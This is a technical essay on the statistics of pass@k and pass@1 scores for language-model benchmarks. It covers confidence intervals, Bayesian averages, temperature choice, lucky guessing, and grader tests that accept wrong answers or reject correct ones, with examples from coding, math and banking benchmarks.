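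That 0.8 is almost exactly what sampling noise from 20 attempts per task would produce alone, so it supports a claim only about these 98 tasks. Showing that training helps on retail tasks in general would also require knowing how much the gap varies from task to task. The gap clearly does vary, since the observed pass rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37.

Pairing, which means comparing two models on the same problems, removes error that comes from the choice of problems. A claim about a fixed list of problems has no such error. The two models' sampling noise is independent, so the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their sampling variances.

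### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. This approximation is poor with 30 problems and a score near 0% or 100%.

If a model solves 29 of 30 problems at n = k, the 95% interval runs from 90% to 103%. If it solves all 30, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is exactly 100%. A model with a true score of 95% has a 21% chance of solving all 30 randomly chosen problems, so its 95% interval excludes the true score at least 21% of the time.

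Paired comparisons have the same weakness. In the example above, B's 10-point lead comes entirely from three problems. If the two models were equally good, the same model would do better on all three a quarter of the time. The lead is therefore weak evidence that B is better, even though it is 1.8 paired standard errors, which looks close to significant.

Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper against using such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) cites their finding that the intervals often understate uncertainty, and adopts the Bayesian alternative that Bowyer's group favours. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate is before seeing any data, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. A uniform prior treats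 every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 30 successes in 30 problems, it gives a 95% interval from 89% to 99.9%, which has a sensible width and doesn't exceed 100%.

### Do rankings settle faster with a Bayesian average?

Hariri and colleagues go further and recommend replacing pass@k altogether. Their measure, Bayes@N, estimates the average success rate of a single attempt. (The N in that name is the number of trials per problem, here n.) With a uniform prior, a problem with c correct answers in n trials has a posterior mean of (c + 1)/(n + 2), as if the model had made two extra attempts and got one right. Eight failures in eight attempts give 0.1 instead of 0. Averaging over the benchmark gives

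μ = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2) + [n/(n + 2)] · a,

where a is plain average accuracy, the usual estimate of pass@1. For two models with the same n, the constant 1/(n + 2) and the multiplier n/(n + 2) are the same, so whichever has the higher a also has the higher μ. With eight trials, accuracies of 60% and 70% become 58% and 66%. The Bayesian average therefore always ranks models exactly as plain accuracy does, as Hariri and colleagues prove. What it adds is an error bar that doesn't collapse to zero. Writing m_i for the posterior mean on problem i, the variance is

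σ² = (1/N²) Σ_i m_i(1 − m_i)/(n + 3).

Here σ measures only the uncertainty for a fixed list of problems. With 30 problems and 80 trials, it cannot exceed 1 percentage point, however unrepresentative the 30 problems are.

Even with a fixed set of problems, distinguishing models with similar success rates takes many samples per problem. Hariri and colleagues simulated each model as a set of 30 biased coins, one per problem. Two of the models had average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 trials per problem, the Bayesian average ranked these two correctly 83.7% of the time. Reaching about 95% took 199 trials per problem.

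In the main experiment, the researchers ran 11 model configurations on four sets of 30 problems: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). They ran 80 trials per problem for each model at temperature 0.6 and used the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials as the reference. Then they resampled the trials 100,000 times and recorded how many trials each measure needed before its ranking matched the reference and stayed that way.

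| | Bayesian average | Best pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 trials | 69.5 trials |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 trials | 48.5 trials |

On the two AIME sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 trials. The Bayesian average's rankings also never settled in some resamplings of the 2025 AIME. Adding models made it harder to reach a stable ranking. With 20 models, every set had at least one resampling that failed to settle. When models with scores too close to separate were counted as tied, the 20 models shared only 11 distinct ranks on the 2025 AIME.

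These results are useful for ranking models by single-attempt accuracy. They are weaker evidence that pass@k is unreliable, because the experiment measures how soon each metric's ranking agrees with a pass@1 ranking computed from more trials, and pass@k measures something different from pass@1.

A model that succeeds 60% of the time on every problem has a lower pass@1 than a model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest (60% against 70%), but a higher pass@8 (more than 99% against 70%). Both rankings are correct. With unlimited trials the pass@8 ranking would be stable, but under the test used by Hariri and colleagues it would count as never having converged.

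Noise surely causes part of the delay. In the coin simulation, every measure eventually reached the same ranking, but pass@k took longer. That fits the variance formulas, since pass@k magnifies errors on hard problems. The true orders by pass@1 and pass@k evidently agreed for those coins, but they need not agree for real models. On the real benchmarks, the paper's appendix reports no convergence at all for pass@4 and pass@8. If noise were the only obstacle, at least a few of the 100,000 resamplings should have settled on the reference order by luck, so those measures were probably converging on a different order. Comparing each pass@k ranking with the ranking by the same pass@k over all 80 trials would separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the 25 or so extra trials on HMMT are an upper limit on the delay caused by noise.

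The variance of pass@k has a closed form. The formula for n = k takes one line, and the exact formula for any n is a sum of k terms that a computer evaluates instantly. Another objection from Hariri and colleagues, that pass@k "lacks closed-form expressions for variance" and so depends on heavy computation such as bootstrapping, is therefore mistaken. Their own software package, Scorio, includes a closed-form Bayesian mean and variance for pass@k. For a problem with c successes in n trials, it computes the posterior average of (1−p)^k as a ratio of beta functions (standard integrals that most statistics software can evaluate) and subtracts it from 1 to get the mean.

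The prior strongly affects that Bayesian version when n is small. Even a uniform prior on p implies an average pass@8 of 0.89 before the model attempts any problem. After eight failures in eight attempts, the posterior mean of pass@8 is still 0.47, whereas the unbiased estimate is 0. If a model fails all eight attempts on 12 of 30 problems, the prior's effect on those 12 adds 19 points to the benchmark score. If the model fails all of 80 attempts on each of them, the prior adds less than 4 points.

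The guarantee about rankings doesn't hold for pass@k either. Suppose two models make eight attempts at each of three problems. The first gets one correct answer on each problem, and the second gets all eight right on two problems and none on the third. The unbiased estimates of pass@8 are 100% for the first model and 67% for the second, but the Bayesian estimates are 74% and 82%, which reverses the ranking.

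## What pass@1 and pass@8 say together

A benchmark's pass@k curve is the average of one curve, 1 − (1 − p)^k, for each problem. Problems with a high p level off after two or three attempts, problems with a low p climb slowly for a long time, and problems with a p of exactly 0 or 1 contribute flat lines. The shape of the average therefore reflects the difficulty distribution, which is how the success rates are spread over the problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the link as an integral. If f(p) is the density of problems with success rate p, then

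pass@k = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that this distribution depends on the model and the grader as well as the problems, since a task that is easy for one agent can be hard for another. Two models can have the same pass@1 on a benchmark but very different distributions.

### Three models

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models. Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Suppose we add a model C that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

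| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 75% | 93.8% | 99.6% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model C's pass@1 is 10 points higher than A's, but its pass@8 is almost 40 points lower. A is the better choice for someone with a test suite that reliably rejects wrong programs, but C is better for someone who has to use the first answer.

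Dragoi and colleagues also prove a result that helps interpret such reversals. Let G(t) be the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least some threshold t. If one model's G is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So if two models' true scores swap places between k = 1 and k = 8, each model must have the higher G at some threshold. Here, A has more problems with a success rate of at least 50%, and C has more with a success rate of 100%.

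### How far apart the scores can be

Suppose a model's pass@1 is m. Its pass@8 can't be lower than m, because seven more attempts can't undo a success. The two are equal only if every p is 0 or 1, as for models B and C. Pass@8 is highest when every problem has the same success rate, so

m ≤ pass@8 ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^8.

The upper limit follows from Jensen's inequality. For example, if two problems both have p = 0.3, each has a pass@8 of 94%. If p falls to 0.1 for one and rises to 0.5 for the other, average pass@1 stays the same, but average pass@8 drops to 78%, because the first problem's pass@8 falls to 57% while the second's rises only to 99.6%.

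With a pass@1 of 30%, pass@8 can be anywhere from 30% to 94%. The range is narrower near the ends of the scale. It runs from 10% to 57% when pass@1 is 10%, and from 90% to 100% when pass@1 is 90%. The largest possible gap between the two scores is 65 percentage points, when pass@1 is about 26%.

Comparing percentage-point gaps between models of different strength is therefore risky. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) ran eight models eight times on each of 480 tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. GPT-5.2 rose from 23.0% at k = 1 to 40.0% at k = 8, and Kimi K2 Thinking rose from 4.0% to 14.4%. GPT-5.2 has the larger gap, but it could have reached 88%, so it made only about a quarter of the possible gain. Kimi K2 Thinking could have reached 28%, so it made more than 40% of its possible gain.

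(The limits apply to true scores, and estimates can break the upper one. If a model solves every problem exactly once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@1 is 12.5% and its estimated pass@8 is 100%, although the limit for 12.5% is 66%.)

### Why pooling overstates pass@8

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula for a single problem also gives the upper limit. For GPT-5.2 on APEX-Agents, the result would be a predicted pass@8 of 88%, more than twice the measured 40%. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this shortcut for any k above 1.

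The plug-in estimator errs in the opposite direction, understating pass@8. Spreading out the success rates lowers the average of the curve. Pooling overstates pass@8 because it discards the real differences between problems. The plug-in estimator keeps those differences but adds sampling noise, which spreads the estimated rates further.

Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have p = 0.1, the other half have p = 0.9, and the evaluator draws eight samples for each problem. The true pass@8 is 78.5%. The pooled formula gives 99.6% at the true average p of 0.5, while the plug-in estimator averages 71.1%. Drawing more samples would move the plug-in figure towards 78.5% but would not change the pooled figure.

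### Measuring the spread with two attempts

For one problem, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², which expands to 2p − p². Averaging over the benchmark gives

pass@2 = 2·mean(p) − mean(p²).

Since mean(p) is pass@1, the two scores together give mean(p²). The variance of p is mean(p²) minus the square of mean(p), so

variance of p = 2·pass@1 − pass@2 − (pass@1)².

For model A, the variance is 1 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0, as expected when every problem has the same p. For model B, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible with a pass@1 of 50%.

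The calculation needs at least two samples per problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* proves that, given enough problems, n samples per problem determine the average of any polynomial in p up to degree n. One sample per problem determines only mean(p), so no number of problems would distinguish A from B. Eight samples determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p⁸, but different distributions of p can have the same eight averages.

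The evaluator should use the unbiased estimate of pass@2 here instead of taking the variance of the observed success rates directly. With eight samples per problem, model A's observed rates would have a standard deviation of 0.18 from sampling noise alone, even though its true rate is the same on every problem.

### What eight attempts pick up

The effect of seven extra attempts depends heavily on p:

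| Success rate p | pass@8 | Gain over pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 21.6% | 18.6 |
| 0.10 | 57.0% | 47.0 |
| 0.26 | 91.0% | 65.0 |
| 0.33 | 95.9% | 62.9 |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 49.6 |
| 0.90 | 100.0% | 10.0 |

Pass@8 mainly detects problems that the model solves between a few percent and about a third of the time, which a single attempt usually fails. Above a third, pass@8 is so close to 100% that it hardly distinguishes a problem the model solves 40% of the time from one it always solves. If the model had a 0.1% success rate on each of 100 problems, eight attempts at each would solve fewer than one problem on average, much the same result as if they were all impossible.

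The function G(t) gives another way to see this. Dragoi and colleagues show that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)^(k−1) G(t) dt,

which makes pass@k a weighted average of the share of problems solved at each level of reliability. For k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight. For k = 8, thresholds below 0.1 carry 57% of the weight, and those below a third carry 96%.

A model with a pass@8 near zero on long problems can therefore still be fairly good at the individual steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five independent steps, all of which must be right. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, p is 0.3^5, or 0.0024, and pass@8 is about 2%. At 70% per step, p is 0.17 and pass@8 is 77%. Real steps are rarely independent, but models do complete whole tasks far less often than they pass individual steps. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026),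 a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed only 18.5% of whole-task attempts. It solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

### Banking tasks and audit papers

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, gave four models 25 tasks at a simulated bank, with eight attempts at each. The agent assists a relationship manager, played by another language model, who supplies information, handles requests for approval and sometimes changes his instructions. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. Rupawalla reports the share of pairs of attempts in which both pass, which estimates mean(p²), so the formulas above give pass@2 and the spread:

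| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@8 | Standard deviation of p | Tasks passed 0 / 1–7 / 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 58.4% | 72% | 0.32 | 7 / 16 / 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 48.7% | 56% | 0.43 | 11 / 9 / 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 52.7% | 76% | 0.26 | 6 / 18 / 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 57.0% | 88% | 0.16 | 3 / 22 / 0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol resembles model B. It either can or can't do most tasks, so retries help little. Grok 4.7 resembles model A. It passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none every time, and its pass@8 is not far below 97%, the limit for a model with its pass@1. Sol's pass@1 is 6 points higher than Grok's, but its pass@8 is 32 points lower.

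Sol's lead at k = 1 could easily be chance. Sol's 95% interval runs from 25.5% to 59.5%, and Grok's from 27.5% to 45.5%. Sol's is nearly twice as wide because its success rates vary more between tasks. The evidence for Grok's lead at k = 8 is stronger. If Grok passed every task that Sol passed and eight more, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. In the least favourable case, where Grok passed 11 tasks that Sol failed and Sol passed 3 that Grok failed, the figure is about 6%.

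The success rate p depends on everything that varies between attempts, including the environment, so some of Grok's variation might come from the simulated manager, whose replies differ each time. But Grok was also inconsistent on a separate set of 25 tasks without the manager, passing 19 of them on some attempts but not all. On this set, Grok and Sol each passed 20 tasks at k = 8, but at k = 1 Grok scored 34% and Sol 55%.

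Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 audit workpapers, which are spreadsheets that document an auditor's checks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same pass@1, 44.2% and 43.6%, but Sol completed 29 workpapers at least once and Astra completed 34. Grok 4.6 had a higher pass@1 than both, 47.2%, but also completed only 29. A difference of five workpapers is weak evidence about audit work in general. Even if Astra completed all of Sol's 29 and five more, chance would produce such a one-sided result 6% of the time.

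Two models can also have nearly the same pass@1 and pass@8 but differ in how often they pass each task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both scored about 29% at k = 1, and both completed 26 workpapers within eight runs. GLM-5.2 completed seven of its 26 in every run and the other 19 in an average of 2.6 runs out of eight. Kimi K3 didn't complete any workpaper in every run, but it completed its 26 in an average of four runs out of eight. Their pass@2 scores differ slightly, at 38% and 41%, but a table of how many tasks each model passed 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8 times would show the difference directly. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer to fix software, includes such a table for its three attempts per task. In one domain, Claude Fable 5 solved 41.7% of the tasks all three times and never solved 38.9%. In another, it solved 13.8% all three times and never solved 58.6%.

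### Reading a large gap

A large gap between pass@1 and pass@8 shows that a model often fails at problems it sometimes solves. Milletarì and Kundu describe the gap as revealing solutions that the model can produce, but not consistently. This description is correct, but it doesn't explain why the results vary.

The model may be able to work out the right steps but carry them out unreliably. In a Bank-World task about returned purchases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks on two of eight attempts. On five others it charged the customer twice for the same fees, by subtracting them from the refund and then collecting them separately.

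Alternatively, the model may choose between several strategies, only some of which work. To test this, Wang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on planning, had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 programming problems that it solved only some of the time, then sampled 25 programs from each idea. Once the idea was fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%. A success rate of 0.2 could therefore mean that the model picks a working idea one time in five and then codes it reliably. The same experiment can separate the two explanations for other models. If success rates stay in the middle when the idea is fixed, the model is struggling to turn the idea into correct code.

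A model can have a high pass@8 without exploring different methods. If it tries the same method every time and makes a careless slip half the time, its pass@8 is 99.6%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a common interpretation that doesn't account for this, describing pass@1 as rewarding exploitation, meaning that a model concentrates on correct answers, and larger k as rewarding exploration.

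Guessing can also widen the gap when there are few possible answers, so evaluators should check whether the reasoning behind the rare successes is sound. They can also test whether the model does better when given more time on a single attempt. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at several reasoning settings. At the medium setting, its pass@1 was 43.6% and its pass@8 was 76%. At the maximum setting, its pass@1 was 71.1%. One maximum-effort attempt cost $8.27, less than three medium ones at $2.96 each, which would have given a pass@3 of 65%. This suggests that many of the medium-effort failures were avoidable, but confirming it would require checking that the extra successes came on the same workpapers.

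### Reading a small gap

A model that does nearly as well on one attempt as on eight may simply be consistent. On the audit benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed eight workpapers on every attempt and never completed 25 others, so a retry could change the result for only 12. Its score rose from 27.5% at pass@1 to 44% at pass@8, the smallest rise among the models with a pass@1 below 60%.

Consistency on failed problems is less desirable, because it can come from narrow sampling, with the model repeating the same mistake. In one Bank-World task, the agent must divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong on all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 on seven, and all 15 failures produced the same wrong payments. Those payments fit a calculation that omits a $275 receivable.

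Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, found an extreme case on two sets of multiple-choice logic questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered roughly 70% correctly with its most probable answer, and eight random samples recovered only about another 2% of the questions. Random guessing among four options would have recovered 90% of the ones it missed, so the samples must have kept returning to the same wrong options. (Liu and colleagues measured pass@1 from a single answer at temperature 0 instead of an average over samples, so it doesn't equal mean(p), and neither the limits on pass@8 nor the formula for the spread applies to it.)

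Counting the distinct wrong answers is an easy way to detect narrow sampling. If all eight samples give the same wrong answer, that suggests a fixed misconception or sometimes an error in the answer key. Eight different wrong answers suggest that the model has no workable approach.

A small gap can also come from the benchmark. A model with a pass@1 of 97% can gain at most 3 points from retries, however erratic it is on the remaining problems. Very hard problems also keep the gap small. In Multi-step SWE, 38 of the 69 tasks went unsolved by all nine models in four attempts each, so those tasks added nothing to any model's gap.

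## How temperature, guessing and faulty tests change the score

The success rate p depends not only on the model but also on the prompt, the temperature, the limit on answer length, the rule for extracting a final answer, and the grader. Changing any of these may affect pass@8 very differently from pass@1.

The length limit alone can decide which of two models scores higher. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with DeepScaleR-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, on 1,000 mathematics problems. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of the original model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. DeepScaleR scored higher at every k up to 64. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the unfinished shares fell to 5.6% for the original model and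 0.4% for DeepScaleR. DeepScaleR still scored higher at small k, but the original model overtook it at larger k, by more than noise would explain.

### Why the best temperature can depend on k

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. On a problem that the model usually gets right, this mostly adds mistakes. On a problem where the model's favourite approach is wrong, it can make a correct alternative more likely. Suppose a benchmark has one problem of each kind:

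| | p, easy problem | p, hard problem | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.90 | 0.01 | 45.5% | 53.9% |
| High temperature | 0.70 | 0.10 | 40.0% | 78.5% |

The higher temperature lowers pass@1 by 5.5 points and raises pass@8 by almost 25. The lower success rate on the easy problem barely affects pass@8, because a model with p = 0.7 almost never fails eight times in a row.

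In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that samples are more diverse at higher temperatures, which improves pass@k when k is large because only one of the k samples has to be correct.

That explanation is incomplete. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) notes that the best temperature for any single problem is the same at every k, because 1 − (1 − p)^k always rises with p. In the table, the low temperature is better for the easy problem at both k = 1 and k = 8. The best temperature for the benchmark changes with k only because a larger k gives more weight to hard problems, which may respond differently to temperature.

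Jeong proves that the best temperature rises with k if a higher temperature always helps low-p problems proportionally more (or hurts them less) and the benchmark's score has a single peak as temperature varies. Without these conditions it can fall, as in an example he constructs. A fifth of the problems have p = 0.7 − 0.6T, and the rest have p = 0.2 + 0.6T, for temperatures from 0 to 1. The best temperature for pass@1 is 1, where the majority reach p = 0.8 and the minority drop to 0.1. For pass@8 it is about 0.51, because lowering the temperature from 1 greatly raises the minority's pass@8 and barely reduces the majority's.

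### What newer models show

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p changes with temperature on individual problems. They typically took 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. For almost every problem, either the model solved it at temperature 0 and p fell as the temperature rose, or the model failed at temperature 0 and p rose to a single peak before falling. Every fixed temperature lost about 10% at some k compared with the best possible mixture of temperatures, but choosing a single temperature separately for each k recovered most of the loss.

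Their analysis also shows that the choice of temperature depends mainly on the problems to which pass@k is most sensitive. For k = 8, these are problems with p between about 2% and 33%. *CarBoN* (2025) learns a temperature for each setting and likewise found that this temperature rose with the number of samples and the difficulty of the problems.

The old advice to use a low temperature for pass@1 is less well supported. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that higher temperatures gave better peak pass@1. Scores for the same model differed by up to 15 points between temperatures. Some of that difference is noise, since ten runs of a 30-problem test leave a standard error of up to 2.9 points.

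A low temperature can hurt a reasoning model by getting it stuck in loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B at temperatures 0 and 0.6. At 0.6, the share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, the share that hit the length limit halved, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. Compression probably makes looping worse, so the effect on ordinary models may be smaller.

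In other tests, temperature hardly affected single answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent models on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy barely changed between temperatures 0 and 1.2, but its pass@1,024 differed clearly. The differences at large k can also be small. For a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports a pass@256 of 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8, so the middle setting was best even at a large k.

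Wu and colleagues argue that a model solves different hard problems at different temperatures, and that pooling samples across temperatures reveals more of what it can do. Pooling 12 temperatures with 1,024 samples each, plus one answer at temperature 0, raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME from 60.0% to 73.3%. Pooling also used twelve times as many samples, so they checked the effect of sample size by drawing 13,312 samples at one temperature. They found no further valid solutions that way, while varying the temperature gained 6.7 points. That gain is two problems on a 30-problem exam, so I consider the evidence suggestive.

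The case study is even weaker evidence. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the success rate were the same at both temperatures, two successes would still come from the same temperature half the time.

### One temperature, or the best for each k?

If the evaluator uses one temperature for every k, each problem has a single success rate p, and pass@1 and pass@8 depend on the same set of rates. If she picks the best temperature for each k, the two scores depend on different sets, so she can't use them to work out the spread of p or treat the gap between them as the gain from retrying. But the higher scores better show what a user could get by tuning the temperature for a given number of attempts.

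The choice of temperature can also reverse a ranking. Another model with a pass@8 of 65% at every temperature would rank above the model in the table above at the low temperature and below it at the high one.

Comparing models at the same temperature can be unfair, since that temperature may suit one model better. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 0.6 for both the base models and the versions trained with reinforcement learning. The base models got worse above 1.0, while the trained ones were fairly stable. Because training had made the outputs less varied, they also raised the trained model's temperature, from 0.6 to 0.9 on one benchmark, until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but still trailed the base model's at large k, so that result did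 not depend on using the same temperature.

Temperature did matter in another comparison. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B against Polaris-4B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B never matched Polaris-4B. When they pooled its answers from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, it solved 27 of 30 problems, the same number as Polaris-4B. But they ran Polaris-4B only at 1.4, so the result doesn't show how much it would have gained from pooling.

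Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend giving each model its own best temperature. Choosing that temperature from the test results themselves can inflate the score. If eleven temperatures were equally good and each score had a sampling error of 2 points, the highest of the eleven would be about 3 points too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the temperature on separate problems, which don't need to match the benchmark closely. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on sets with heavily distorted difficulty, about 90% of the choices lowered the score on the original set by less than 10%.

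### Lucky guesses

The pass@k formula also gives the chance of a lucky hit, with the chance of guessing right on one attempt as p. For a pure guesser who treats every possible answer as equally likely:

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |

Multiple-choice questions are nearly useless for comparing models by pass@8, because repeated guessing usually finds the right answer. With four options per question, a model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest scores 62.5% at k = 1, while a model that guesses every answer scores 25%. At k = 8, they score 95% and 90%.

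The second row fits the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. At k = 8, guessing has a negligible effect on the score. At k = 1,024, a model that guessed uniformly at random on 12 problems it couldn't solve would get between seven and eight of them right on average, which would add about 26 percentage points to its score on a 30-problem exam.

Models guess some numbers more often than others. If a model has no information about the answer, this unevenness lowers its chances, so on average it can't beat the 64%. But a problem usually gives some information. If the answer must be a multiple of 50, only 20 candidates remain, and eight uniformly random guesses among them include the right one 34% of the time.

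Wu and colleagues saw signs of guessing at very large k. Increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 seemed to solve more AIME problems, but when GPT-5 checked the reasoning against human solutions, it rejected all the new successes. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compares automatic and manual marking, found right answers with wrong reasoning at every sample count, and more of them on harder benchmarks.

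Evaluators can remove guessable questions or check the chain of thought behind rare successes. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their visual benchmarks. For the 2024 AIME, they asked a model to answer without any reasoning and dropped the problems it got right at least once but rarely, for example less than 5% of the time. That left 18 of the 30 problems. They describe this filter as heuristic, but the number of problems it removes depends on how many answers are drawn. With 1,024 uniformly random guesses per problem, it would remove almost two-thirds of the problems, even if none were easier to guess than the others.

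### Tests that accept wrong answers

Yue and colleagues consider pass@k reliable for code because a program is very unlikely to pass a suite of unit tests by luck. The greater risk is that an almost correct program passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a HumanEval problem that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

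If a grader accepts a share a of wrong attempts and rejects a share r of correct ones, the success rate that the evaluator measures is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, the low-temperature model from the first table (p = 0.90 and p = 0.01) has a measured pass@1 of 48.2%, slightly above the true 45.5%. Its measured pass@8 is 69.4%, well above the true 53.9%. Nearly all the extra error comes from the hard problem, where all eight programs are usually wrong but the problem counts as solved if the tests accept any one of them.

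Stroebl and colleagues measured this with real models. They drew at least 200 samples per problem on HumanEval, used its original tests to accept or reject programs, and then ran the accepted programs through HumanEval+, which has many more tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. This happens even though the samples are independent, because models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard problems. In the two-problem example, a user who takes the first accepted program gets a wrong one 6% of the time at k = 1 and 24% of the time at k = 8.

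The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also calculated how many attempts a user should allow if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. For all four models in that analysis, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even if computing were free.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many samples they drew, because even their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first try. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, which is compatible with this finding because stronger models also produce fewer wrong answers. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and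 the tests accept 20% of its errors, 2% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and the tests accept 5% of its errors, 17% of its accepted programs are wrong. An evaluator therefore can't measure a grader's error rate on one model and use it to correct another model's score.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Occasional rejections of correct answers lower pass@k only slightly when k is large. If p is 0.5 and the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct answers at random, measured pass@1 halves to 25%, but measured pass@8 is still 90%. A test that rejects every correct solution to a problem is more serious, because the measured p is zero and more attempts don't help. If a fifth of a benchmark's problems have such tests, no model can score above 80% with correct solutions at any k.

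In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this happened in practice. Two audits by OpenAI have since shown that something close to it is common. The first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the task description didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

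OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The faults can lower or raise a model's score. Most involve overly strict tests or unclear instructions, but some tests let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

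Not counting those lenient tests, 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that should make most correct solutions fail. If every correct solution to these tasks failed, no model could score above about 77%. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, so models must be passing some tasks that a correct solution would normally fail.

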